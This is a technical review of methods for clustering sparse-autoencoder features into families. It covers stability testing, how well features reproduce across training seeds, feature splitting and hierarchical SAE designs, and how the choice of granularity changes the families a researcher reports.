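The function also counts how often a cluster "dissolves", which happens when its best overlap in a run is 0.5 or less. By default, the function treats a noise group like any other cluster, so a large noise group could be mistaken for a stable cluster. Researchers who use the function with HDBSCAN should turn on its noisemethod option, which compares noise only with noise.

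Small clusters have more trouble meeting these thresholds. If one member is replaced, a cluster of 3 has an overlap of 0.5 and counts as dissolved, while a cluster of 20 has an overlap of 0.90. The control vectors in step 5 help because a researcher can compare each cluster with control clusters of the same size. Von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, describes a similar correction for whole clusterings, which divides their instability by that of data without clusters. The correction is needed because instability tends to rise with the number of clusters the algorithm is told to find, even when the data have none, although she adds that in her experience it often made no difference.

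The size of the subset also matters. Hennig's thresholds are for the bootstrap, which draws as many points as the dataset has, with replacement. By default, the R function uses each drawn point only once, which leaves about 63% of the features. A family of five would remain complete in only about 10% of such samples, and HDBSCAN with a min_cluster_size of 5 could not find it in the rest. Random subsets containing 90% of the features would keep the family complete 59% of the time. Even then, the researcher should lower min_cluster_size or test only larger clusters.

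Researchers can also keep every feature and add a little random noise to its vector. If the noise has length t and they then rescale the vectors to length one, a cosine of c between two features becomes about c / (1 + t²). With t at 0.3, a cosine of 0.7 falls to 0.64. Mourer and colleagues found added noise more reliable than resampling for choosing the number of clusters, but according to the R manual, it performed poorly in Hennig's tests of single clusters.

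Consensus clustering combines the runs instead of comparing each with a reference. For every pair of features, the researcher computes

M(i, j) = runs in which i and j share a cluster / runs that include both

R-universe's *Package 'ClusBoot'* documents software that produces such a matrix from bootstrap samples. The researcher can then group features with high values of M, using 1 − M as a distance. The matrix also distinguishes a family's consistent members from its occasional ones. If six features almost always cluster together and two others join them in half the runs, the researcher can report six members and two doubtful ones. Pairs of features labeled as noise should count as separate, or the noise will appear as the most stable group in the matrix.

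### Can the wrong clusters be stable?

Clusters can return every time and still be wrong. The best-known theoretical argument concerns the number of clusters, K, in k-means. Von Luxburg defines instability as the expected distance between the clusterings of two samples from the same source:

Instab(K, n) = E[d(C_K(S), C_K(S′))]

S and S′ are samples of n points, and d is the share of points on which the clusterings disagree after the clusters are renamed to match as closely as possible.

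In 2006, Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál proved that if k-means always finds the best possible solution, its instability depends on whether that solution is unique. If it is, every large sample leads to almost the same clusters and instability approaches 0, even if K is wrong. In the ten-feature example, A and B are closer to each other than to C, so k-means with K = 2 will merge A and B every time. The result is unstable only if there is a tie. If the three groups were equally large and equally far apart, merging any two would be equally good, and two runs would merge the same pair only a third of the time. Real data rarely have such symmetry, so this kind of instability would seldom reveal a wrong K.

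One reply is that k-means, as run in practice, starts from random centres and does not always find the best solution. Bubeck, Meila and von Luxburg (2009), in *How the initialization affects the stability of the k-means algorithm*, studied two well-separated bell curves on a line. With K = 2 and a good method for choosing the starting centres, k-means returns the two groups almost every time. With K = 3, it splits the first group in about half the runs and the second group in the rest, so the result is unstable. A second reply, from Shamir and Tishby, is that instability can shrink at different rates for different values of K. Instability tends to be larger when a border between clusters passes through a crowded region, as it must when k-means splits a real group.

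Both replies show that stability can detect too many clusters, but not that it can detect too few, because a merged group may be stable or unstable depending on small details of the data. To detect too few clusters as well, Mourer and colleagues cluster again inside each cluster and subtract the stability of those inner splits from the stability of the whole clustering. The merged cluster AB would score lower because its split into A and B is also stable.

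This theory gives only limited guidance for feature families. HDBSCAN's excess-of-mass rule also chooses the selection of clusters with the highest total score, so a selection that scores far above the alternatives will probably be chosen again, whether or not its clusters are families. But von Luxburg warns that the k-means results apply to about 10 clusters rather than 100, and Lim and colleagues' clusterings had hundreds in a single layer. With that many clusters, it is more useful to check which ones return than whether their total number is right.

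Data that form a continuum can also produce stable clusters. Von Wegner and Hermann simulated systems with no separate groups, and the k-means centres still matched from run to run more closely than randomly drawn points did.

### Do new SAEs learn the same features?

SAEs trained on the same data learn partly different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features on the language model Pythia-160M. They used the same data in the same order for both and changed only the random starting weights.

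Features have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose matched them with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They did this once with encoder vectors and once with decoder vectors, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each pairing. By this standard, the SAEs shared only 42% of their features. Two SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, shared 30%. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in one SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

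A feature with a good label may not return in another SAE. One Pythia feature fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.865 out of 1 at identifying texts that activate it, but the feature it was matched with in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They argue that researchers should make consistency a standard test of SAEs, and propose measuring it with

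PW-MCC = (1/n) × max over pairings of Σ |cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)|

where aᵢ and bⱼ are paired decoder vectors and n is the number of pairs. The best SAEs they trained on Pythia-160M scored about 0.80. This conflicts less with the 42% than it seems to. If three quarters of the pairs had a cosine of 0.97 and the rest had 0.3, the average would also be 0.80. Song and colleagues also used dictionaries half the size, which tend to overlap more, and chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency. Their use of absolute values is questionable too, since it counts two opposite directions as a perfect match, although a feature's activation cannot be negative.

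The average similarity of a pair rose from 0.51 for the rarest features to 0.96 for the most frequent, so clusters of rare features are less likely to come back. But low consistency doesn't always mean the features are wrong. When Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 features to learn 80 known directions, its match to the true directions was 0.95, but the match between runs was only 0.77. The SAE had more features than it needed, so each run learned a different set of good approximations.

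Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, followed single features across far more runs. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on layer 7 of GPT-2. For a given feature, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a match, meaning a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of the features had a match in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% had a match in at most 5%.

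| Study | Features per SAE | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Same partner in both pairings, cosines of at least 0.7 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | About 131,000 | Same as above | 30% |
| Song and colleagues, Pythia-160M | 16,384 | Average absolute cosine of pairs | 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-2 | 16,384 | Returns in at least 95% of the other SAEs | 52% |

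Removing the features that kept returning damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable features. Gerasimov and colleagues chose this ratio because the unstable features rarely fire. Many of the unstable features responded to fragments of words or to punctuation. The researchers also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of those features returned, although their automatic explanations could still score well, so retraining can expose a problem that isn't visible from the labels.

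Studies disagree about which SAE design is most consistent. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained with an activity penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, which keep only the k strongest features on each token. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same, but their penalty-trained SAEs also reconstructed the activations less well. Song and colleagues found that TopK did best, partly because the other type had many rarely active features that lowered its average. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) replace the encoder with a separate search for the best few features on each input. They report 17.6% higher dictionary consistency than the average of six SAE methods, which doesn't show the gain over the best of the six.

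More training data may not make all features stable. When Gerasimov and colleagues extended training to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%.

### Comparing families across SAEs

These studies compare single features, so they do not show how often a cluster returns. A researcher can test this by pairing the features of two SAEs, clustering each dictionary separately, and computing the Jaccard overlap between clusters, treating paired features as the same feature. Features without a partner limit this overlap. If only 42% of the features in a family of 8 have a partner, about 3.4 members can match, so the overlap with another family of 8 cannot exceed about 0.27, even if the clustering worked perfectly. Comparing only paired features removes this limit, but the researcher should then report how many features were left out.

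The pairing method matters less than the standard for a match. Gerasimov and colleagues paired each feature with its nearest neighbour in the other SAE and got almost the same matches as with the Hungarian algorithm. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that encoder and decoder pairings can largely agree while far fewer features are strongly aligned, because a feature's best available partner may still be a poor match. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) makes such cases visible by reporting the average highest cosine, the share of features above 0.7 and the stricter share on which the encoder and decoder pairings agree.

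Researchers could instead pool the features of several SAEs, cluster them, and check whether each cluster has members from every SAE. This works badly with many SAEs. If nine SAEs all learn nearly the same feature, the nine copies form a very tight cluster. That cluster is evidence that one feature is stable, but not that a family of features exists. Researchers should therefore merge near-duplicates before clustering.

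A second SAE can also recover a family without recovering any of its members. For example, the 8 features in a family might all have a cosine of 0.5 with each other because they share one component, while each also has its own component at right angles to the others'. The second SAE could learn the same shared component but divide the remaining eight dimensions along different axes. Each new feature might then have a cosine of 0.68 with some of the old ones and 0.32 with the rest. No pair reaches 0.7, so a count of shared features would be zero. But the new features are about as close to the old family as its own members are to each other. The space spanned by the old family also contains roughly 90% of the new features' squared length, compared with about 1% for the space spanned by eight random directions in 768 dimensions.

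Gerasimov and colleagues showed that SAE training can produce this pattern. They made artificial data from 100 directions in 32 dimensions, with 20 confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but a feature in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. A circle of weekdays could behave similarly, with each SAE placing its features at different points around the circle.

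The evidence from GPT-2 is less specific. The space occupied by one SAE's unstable features also describes another SAE's unstable features well, but it has an effective size of about 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. Two SAEs could share a space that large without sharing any family of eight features.

A researcher can test whether one family returns by comparing the space it spans with the space spanned by each candidate cluster in the new SAE. The researcher then compares the best result with the result for groups of nearest neighbours of the same size. A second test, which does not require individual features to match, is to run both SAEs on the same new texts, add up each family's activity on every token, and correlate the totals. If an old weekday family and a new one are active on the same tokens, they respond to the same thing, even if the two SAEs divide the days among their features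 differently.

A third way to compare runs is by the effects of removing their features. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting how many paired features have matching effects on the model's output when removed, as well as how many have similar decoder vectors. In the image model DINOv2, the share of pairs with matching effects rose from layer 6 to layer 11. The same test could be used on whole families, by removing each one and checking whether the model's predictions change in the same way.

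## How does the choice of granularity change the families one reports?

Granularity can change how many families a researcher reports, how large they are, how much of the dictionary they cover, and whether two related concepts count as one family or two. The clustering settings control granularity directly. The width of the SAE (the number of features in its dictionary) also controls it, because a wider SAE gives the algorithm more and narrower features to group.

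### The ten features under other settings

So far, HDBSCAN has run on the ten-feature example with a min_cluster_size of 3. Other settings give other answers for the same ten features, even when each core distance is still the distance to the second-nearest other feature:

| min_cluster_size | cluster_selection_epsilon | Clusters | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | A, B and C | 100% |
| 4 | 0 | A and B merged, C | 100% |
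| 5 | 0 | None | 0% |
| 5, single cluster allowed | 0 | A and B merged | 60% |
| 3 | 0.55 | A and B merged, C | 100% |

All five answers come from the same tree. Removing the 0.9 link separates the six features in AB from the four in C. With a minimum cluster size of 4, both groups are large enough to become clusters. Removing the 0.5 link then divides AB into two groups of three. Both are below the minimum, so AB ends there without producing new clusters.

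With a minimum of 5, C is also too small. Its four features drop out of the full set at 0.9, and the other six remain until 0.5. No split produces two groups of at least five, so the full set is the only cluster in the tree. HDBSCAN does not return it by default, but does if the researcher turns on allow_single_cluster. The hdbscan library then keeps only the features that stay until the end, those in A and B, and labels the features in C as noise.

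HDBSCAN applies the epsilon of 0.55 after selecting A, B and C. A and B separated at 0.5, below the threshold, so HDBSCAN replaces them with their parent, AB. It keeps C, which separated at 0.9.

A minimum cluster size of 4 merges A and B because they are small, while an epsilon of 0.55 merges them because they are close. If the dictionary also had an isolated group of three features, the larger minimum would drop it and the epsilon would keep it.

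The default for min_samples can also merge A and B. In the hdbscan library, min_samples defaults to the value of min_cluster_size. When that value is 3, each feature's core distance is the distance to its third-nearest other feature. For every feature in A or B, that neighbour is in the other group, 0.5 away. By this measure neither group is denser than the two together, so HDBSCAN returns AB and C. A researcher who chooses between the clusterings by silhouette score will also tend to merge A and B, because the merged clustering scores higher in this example.

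### Wider SAEs and feature splitting

The same min_cluster_size can be easier to meet in a wider SAE, because a wider SAE can split one concept into more features. Templeton and colleagues' three SAEs had one, two and eleven San Francisco features. With a minimum of 3, HDBSCAN could find a San Francisco family only in the largest SAE, although all three were trained on activations from the same language model.

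Bricken and colleagues gave the first detailed account of feature splitting in 2023. They trained SAEs of several widths on a one-layer transformer. The SAE with 512 features had one feature for base64 text, the one with 4,096 had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. The three features together seem to cover the same text as the single feature in the 512-feature SAE. Two of them are the letter and digit features. The third at first seemed to follow no rule, but the researchers then noticed that it responds to base64 strings that decode to readable text, a distinction they had not been looking for.

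They also drew a UMAP map of the decoder vectors from all three dictionaries together, in which the base64 and Arabic script features formed tight clusters. They took this to confirm that related features point in similar directions. But a joint map exaggerates such clusters, because a feature found in all three dictionaries appears three times in almost the same place.

To see how features split, Bricken and colleagues followed three features for technical writing from the smallest dictionary to the larger ones. They computed the cosine similarity between two features' activations twice, once on the tokens where the first feature fires and once on the tokens where the second fires, and linked the features if the higher value was above about 0.4. The resulting structure was "more complex than a tree". Some features split, and others merged parts of several earlier features.

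Their features for the word "the" suggest why. One feature fires on "the" in mathematical prose, and a wider SAE has one for "the" in machine learning text. One of the larger dictionaries has more than a hundred features that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts. Such a feature belongs both with other features for "the" and with features for its subject. HDBSCAN puts each feature in at most one cluster, so it has to group these features by word or by subject, or leave them out.

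The evidence for merging depends on the 0.4 threshold, which Bricken and colleagues chose partly to keep the graph small enough to read. A different threshold would add or remove merges. The links also come from activations, so decoder vectors might not give the same structure.

### Are finely split features units or composites?

Researchers disagree about what the narrow features in a wide SAE are. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that a model has a fixed set of "true features", some of them in tight groups. A small SAE would have too few features to represent each one, so it would cover a whole group with one broad feature. On this view, splitting brings the SAE's features closer to the true ones, a small SAE is a useful summary, and choosing exactly the right number of features matters less.

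The rival view is that many narrow features are composites that SAE training creates because it rewards sparsity. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* illustrates this with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and a blue square then activates two of them. A larger SAE can learn nine features, one for each combination, and a blue square then activates only one. The larger SAE is sparser, but its features contain nothing new about colours or shapes.

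Both views predict that split features will have similar decoder vectors, because true features in a tight group are close together and so are composites that share a part. Finding a cluster therefore does not help decide between the two views.

The same paper looked for the parts directly by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder vectors of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 entries and used about four of them for each vector. It broke an Albert Einstein feature into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with E, and a feature for the Android operating system into parts for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This test was fairly easy, though, because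 the four wrong answers were random features, and a single part such as "science" could rule out most of them.

The meta-SAE's parts also resemble the features of an ordinary SAE of similar width. This resemblance is good evidence that wide dictionaries reuse directions from narrow ones, but it does not show that the wide dictionary's more specific features are merely composites. A meta-SAE is trained to be sparse, and if true features came in tight groups, the shared direction of each group would be an efficient part to learn.

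The meta-SAE also left about 45% of the variance in the decoder vectors unexplained. That remainder could be error, or something specific to each narrow feature that its parts don't capture. Researchers could test this by steering a model with the remainder alone. If the remainder of the Einstein feature made the model more likely to mention relativity, the feature would be more than a combination of its parts.

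Bricken and colleagues give a reason to expect some of these remainders to matter. If a model represented "the" and physics separately, their effects on the next token would add up, so the model would favour words that often follow "the" and words that are common in physics. A feature dedicated to "the" in physics can instead favour the nouns that follow "the" in physics. The researchers think the model probably does represent some combinations this way, but acknowledge that the sparsity penalty may also be pushing their SAEs too far towards such features.

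Some splitting may produce neither units nor useful composites, in which case merging the features would lose little. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The task involves one concept with only two values, which of the two names comes first. For such concepts, SAEs trained on the task tended to learn far more than two features, with no clear interpretation. The same happened in simple artificial models.

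The canonical-units paper argues more broadly that no single SAE width gives a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of parts that cannot be divided further. Its evidence on completeness comes from adding features from a GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 features to one with 768. Features whose cosine similarity with every feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 tended to improve its reconstruction. There were 657 of these, or 43% of the larger SAE's features. One responds to the phrase "make sure", and the most similar features in the smaller SAE have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it.

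The paper studied two language models and did not include very large SAEs. It does not rule out that canonical units exist and that some other method could find them. It recommends trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task.

### Can clustering reverse feature splitting?

Clustering features in a wide SAE can be seen as reversing feature splitting, so that eleven San Francisco features become one again. If the narrow features are true units, the cluster is a convenient summary, and its members describe the model better. If they are composites, the part they share describes the model better, and each member may belong to several families at once.

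The coloured shapes show how much trouble the second case can cause. Suppose each combination is an equal blend of a colour direction and a shape direction, all at right angles to one another. Two combinations that share a colour or a shape then have a cosine of 0.5, and two that share neither have a cosine of 0. The possible results are:

- **The small SAE:** All six features are at right angles, so they form no family.
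- **The large SAE with HDBSCAN:** Every feature has four neighbours at a distance of 0.5, which links all nine into one cluster if the rest of the dictionary is farther away.
- **The large SAE with k-means and three clusters:** Grouping by colour and grouping by shape are equally good solutions, so different starting points can give either.

A researcher could therefore report no families, one family of coloured shapes, three colour families or three shape families from the same model, without making any mistake in the clustering.

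Some features did not split from any feature in the smaller SAE. The "make sure" feature is one example, so a cluster that contained it would not be undoing a split.

A researcher who has a narrower SAE for the same layer can check whether a cluster reverses a split. The cluster's average direction should closely match one feature in the narrower SAE, and that feature should fire wherever any member of the cluster fires. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) states the second condition in terms of sets. If θ is the set of inputs that activate the broad feature and θ₁ to θᵣ are the sets for the narrow ones, then

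θ ≈ θ₁ ∪ θ₂ ∪ … ∪ θᵣ, with almost no overlap between the narrow sets

The same paper defines a feature family as several features that tend to activate together. By these two definitions, the features produced by a clean split are not a family, because they hardly ever activate together. Researchers should state which kind of group they are reporting, since a group that meets one definition often doesn't meet the other.

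### Dictionaries with levels built in

Some newer SAEs learn broad and narrow features at the same time, which could make it unnecessary to recover the levels by clustering. The best known are Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and others introduced in 2025. Their features are arranged in nested blocks, and each block has to reconstruct the activation on its own. This encourages the smallest block to learn general features and leaves the details to the features that larger blocks add.

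One aim is to prevent feature absorption, which makes broad features unreliable. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature for female names. If the SAE also learns a feature for "Lily", it can keep fewer features active by no longer firing the general feature on that name. The general feature then covers every female name except Lily, so a method that looks for features firing together would miss the link between the two.

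Other designs assign each narrow feature to a broad one. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) combines a small top-level SAE with a separate sub-autoencoder for each general concept. In its example, one feature marks whether the text concerns a dog, and a small subspace represents the breeds. *Digging Deeper* (2026) describes a similar design, in which a narrow feature can contribute only when its parent feature is active.

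In these designs, the researcher still chooses the granularity by setting the number of top-level features and the size of each sub-dictionary before training. If every parent has room for the same number of children, the number of families and their maximum size come from these settings and are not findings about the model.

Tree SAEs are more flexible because their features can change parents during training. Cao and colleagues designed them after finding a weakness in the usual test for parent-child pairs, which measures how often the parent fires when the child does.

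A feature that fires very often passes this test as the parent of almost any other feature. One that fired on 20% of tokens had no clear meaning but counted as the parent of most of the interpretable features. A feature for times such as "today" and "morning" appeared to have a child that fires on "Republican" and "Democrat", because the parent was weakly active on those words. O'Neill and colleagues built their families from a similar ratio, so some of their links could have the same problem.

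Cao and colleagues therefore added a second condition. They train a simple classifier to detect when the child is active and use the classifier's weights as the child concept's direction, d*. For a parent p and a child c with decoder vectors d_p and d_c, the score is

R(p, c) = min(d* · d_c, d* · d_p)

The score is high only if both decoder vectors point towards the child concept. The political feature scored much lower with the time feature than two genuine children did.

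They compared four kinds of SAE, each with 24,000 features, on layer 5 of GPT-2. Tree and Matryoshka SAEs both had less splitting and absorption than an ordinary TopK SAE. Tree SAEs also had the largest share of parent–child pairs that met both conditions, but their training pushes them towards those conditions, which makes this result less surprising. Some of their pairs still failed to meet the conditions, and they had many more dead features than the other designs.

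The tree has two other drawbacks for counting families. Each child can have only one parent, so a "blue square" feature cannot belong to both blue and square. The number of children a parent has depends on training loss, because the method gives more children to parents that fire often or reconstruct badly. A large family may therefore indicate a common concept rather than one with many distinct kinds.

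If newer SAEs split features less than a TopK SAE does, clustering their decoder vectors should yield fewer and smaller families. This difference would come from the SAE, not the language model.

### What changes with the level and what does not

Some conclusions hold only at one level of detail, while others hold over a range of settings. Suppose a researcher finds that weekday and month features separate at a cosine distance of 0.5:

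| Conclusion | Does it survive a change of granularity? |
|---|---|
| The SAE has 800 families | No |
| The typical family has five features | No, since min_cluster_size sets the lower limit |
| The families cover 30% of the dictionary | No, and coverage can rise or fall |
| Weekdays and months are separate families | Only at settings fine enough to separate them |
| Weekdays and months separate at 0.5 | Yes, if the distance and min_samples stay the same |
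| The weekday group lies inside a calendar group | Yes within one tree, but perhaps not in another SAE |
| Monday's nearest neighbour is Tuesday | Yes for any clustering settings, but perhaps not in another SAE |

Coarser settings can lower coverage, because more groups fall below the minimum size, but they can also raise it. In the eleven-feature version of the example, HDBSCAN labels the extra feature as noise when it selects A and B. With a minimum size of 4, it selects AB, which includes that feature, and coverage rises from 91% to 100%.

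Clusters found with different values of min_cluster_size and epsilon nest because HDBSCAN takes them all from one tree. Any two clusters from that tree are either nested or completely separate, even if the tree was built from random vectors. Fine clusters that fit inside coarse ones are therefore not evidence of a hierarchy in the model. Nesting would be more informative if it held after a change in min_samples, with activation-based similarity, or in a second SAE, since none of these guarantees it.

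A feature's nearest neighbours depend on SAE width but not on clustering settings. If a wider SAE splits the Monday feature in two, the nearest neighbour of one half may be the other half. A claim about groups, such as "weekday features are closer to each other than to month features", is therefore safer than a claim about a single neighbour.

### A sweep from another field

A 2026 dispute about how similar language models are provides a good example of a parameter sweep. It concerns text embeddings of models' responses, not SAE features, so its results are not evidence about feature families. In 2025, Jiang and others argued that language models form an "Artificial Hivemind" that keeps producing the same ideas. In their main example, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, and the responses formed just two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

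Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 models for metaphors about time and 11 other topics. They collected 750 responses for each topic, converted them to embeddings and ran HDBSCAN with every min_cluster_size from 3 to 100 and every min_samples from 1 to 10. With 12 topics, this came to 11,760 fits. The table gives the median number of clusters across topics for some of these settings:

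| min_cluster_size | min_samples = 1 | min_samples = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.5 | 10 |
| 15 | 11.5 | 8 |
| 30 | 6 | 5 |
| 50 | 4 | 3.5 |

The count falls from 32.5 to 3.5 without any change in the data, so no single number describes how many clusters there are. The fits do support the weaker claim that there are usually more than two, since only 11% of them found two or fewer, mostly with a min_cluster_size above 5% of the responses.

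Schaeffer and colleagues also report that ten of the twelve topics never gave two clusters or fewer anywhere in the sweep. This contradicts the 11% figure. They say that "change" first gave so few clusters at a min_cluster_size of 14 and "food" did so only at one extreme setting, so these two topics could account for at most 871 fits, or about 7%. The claim about ten topics may apply only to the coarser grid in their table.

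Their result is also weaker for the original researchers' data. They obtained responses from 43 of the models in the original project and drew samples of 750 to match the size of their own. HDBSCAN found only two or three clusters in these samples, compared with 11 in their own responses about time. A method that fits a mixture of distributions found 16 to 18.

To avoid relying on geometry, the researchers had a language model read each response and record what the response compared time to. In their data, 80.5% of responses mentioned a river, and many less common comparisons made up the rest. In the original researchers' data, 90.2% mentioned a river and 3.3% mentioned weaving. These results are better evidence against two main clusters than any of the HDBSCAN counts.

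A study of features could copy the sweep and the independent check, but it should also report coverage in every cell of the table, because the number of clusters could stay steady while the number of features they contain changes greatly.

A sweep is less useful if the report then relies on one setting. In *FailureScope*, Saban (2026) used UMAP and HDBSCAN to group 1,253 test questions, mainly by which language models failed them. The paper reports 25 clusters, and a rerun gave 23. Saban tried min_cluster_size values from 5 to 30 and six weights for the wording of the questions, and reports choosing both settings by silhouette score. But the chosen weight of 0.1 has a score of 0.119, while a weight of 0.3 has a score of 0.28. Following the stated rule would therefore have given 14 types of failure instead of 25.

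### How to report families at several levels

A report on feature families should begin with a grid of settings. For a dictionary of 16,384 features, the grid might cover min_cluster_size values of 3, 5, 10, 20 and 50, min_samples values of 2, 5 and 10, and two or three values of epsilon. The report should give the number of clusters, their median and maximum size, and the coverage for each combination. Running the same grid on control vectors would show which combinations produce many clusters even when there are no families.

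The researcher should then give the range over which each named family persists. For the ten-feature example, this would be:

| Group | Distances at which it exists | Largest min_cluster_size at which HDBSCAN selects it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 to 0.2 | 3 |
| B | 0.5 to 0.3 | 3 |
| A and B merged | 0.9 to 0.5 | 4 |
| C | 0.9 to 0.25 | 4 |

The range of distances is more informative than the range of sizes, because the range of sizes partly depends on how many members the family has. A family of three can never be reported at a minimum size of 4, however tight and isolated it is. When min_samples or the SAE changes, the researcher has to match families between runs, for example by Jaccard overlap.

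Publishing the tree is even better, because other researchers could use it to check any row of the grid or choose a level that suits their own purpose. For a fixed distance and min_samples, every min_cluster_size, epsilon and selection rule uses the same tree. The tree is a list of links and their lengths, so it fits in a small file. Each value of min_samples needs its own tree, but two or three would be enough for most uses.

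SAE width needs a separate comparison, in which the researcher looks for close matches to each family's members in a narrower SAE trained on the same layer. If all the members match one feature there, the family probably came from splitting. If they match several, they may be composites, and if they match none, the narrower SAE may have missed the concept. The threshold for a match has to suit the model. The canonical-units paper used a cosine of 0.7 for GPT-2 but 0.4 for Gemma, after exploring the data for each.

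### A map with several levels

Readers who want to explore a dictionary may prefer a tool that lets them move between levels. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, present one called Concept Explorer. It uses HUMAP, a hierarchical version of UMAP, which works in several steps:

1. It builds UMAP's graph of weighted links between neighbours.
2. It takes random walks along the links and counts how often they visit each point.
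3. It keeps the most visited points as landmarks, which form the next, coarser level.
4. It measures how similar the landmarks are by how much their neighbourhoods overlap, then draws them with UMAP.
5. It repeats the process for as many levels as the user wants.

Each landmark represents a region of points on the level below. The user can select a landmark and redraw its region in more detail. The user also sets the number of landmarks on each level, so the number of groups visible at the top depends partly on that setting. Random walks rarely visit a point with few strong links, so an isolated feature is unlikely to appear on the coarser levels.

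Marcílio-Jr and Eler tried the tool on 36,864 SAE features from SmolLM2, a small language model. GPT5-mini wrote a short explanation of each feature from the 16 texts that activated it most, and the researchers turned these explanations into text embeddings. The map therefore shows which features have similar explanations rather than similar decoder vectors. In one example, a landmark covered 20 features for symbols and markers, which the detailed view separated into programming symbols, placeholders and list separators.

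Some of this structure may come from the prompt that produced the explanations. The prompt marked each activating token with double angle brackets, and several explanations include those brackets in what the feature detects. In one explanation, the feature responds to interface commands "highlighted with double-angle-bracket markup". The group of placeholder features, which the researchers illustrate with a pair of empty angle brackets, could be partly an artefact of this mistake.

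The evidence for Concept Explorer is a single demonstration in which Marcílio-Jr and Eler chose the examples and assigned the broad categories themselves. They did not measure whether people find concepts faster or more accurately with it than with a search box or an ordinary UMAP map. They also did not test whether the same groups appear with different explanations, or whether features in the same region have similar decoder vectors or similar effects on the model.
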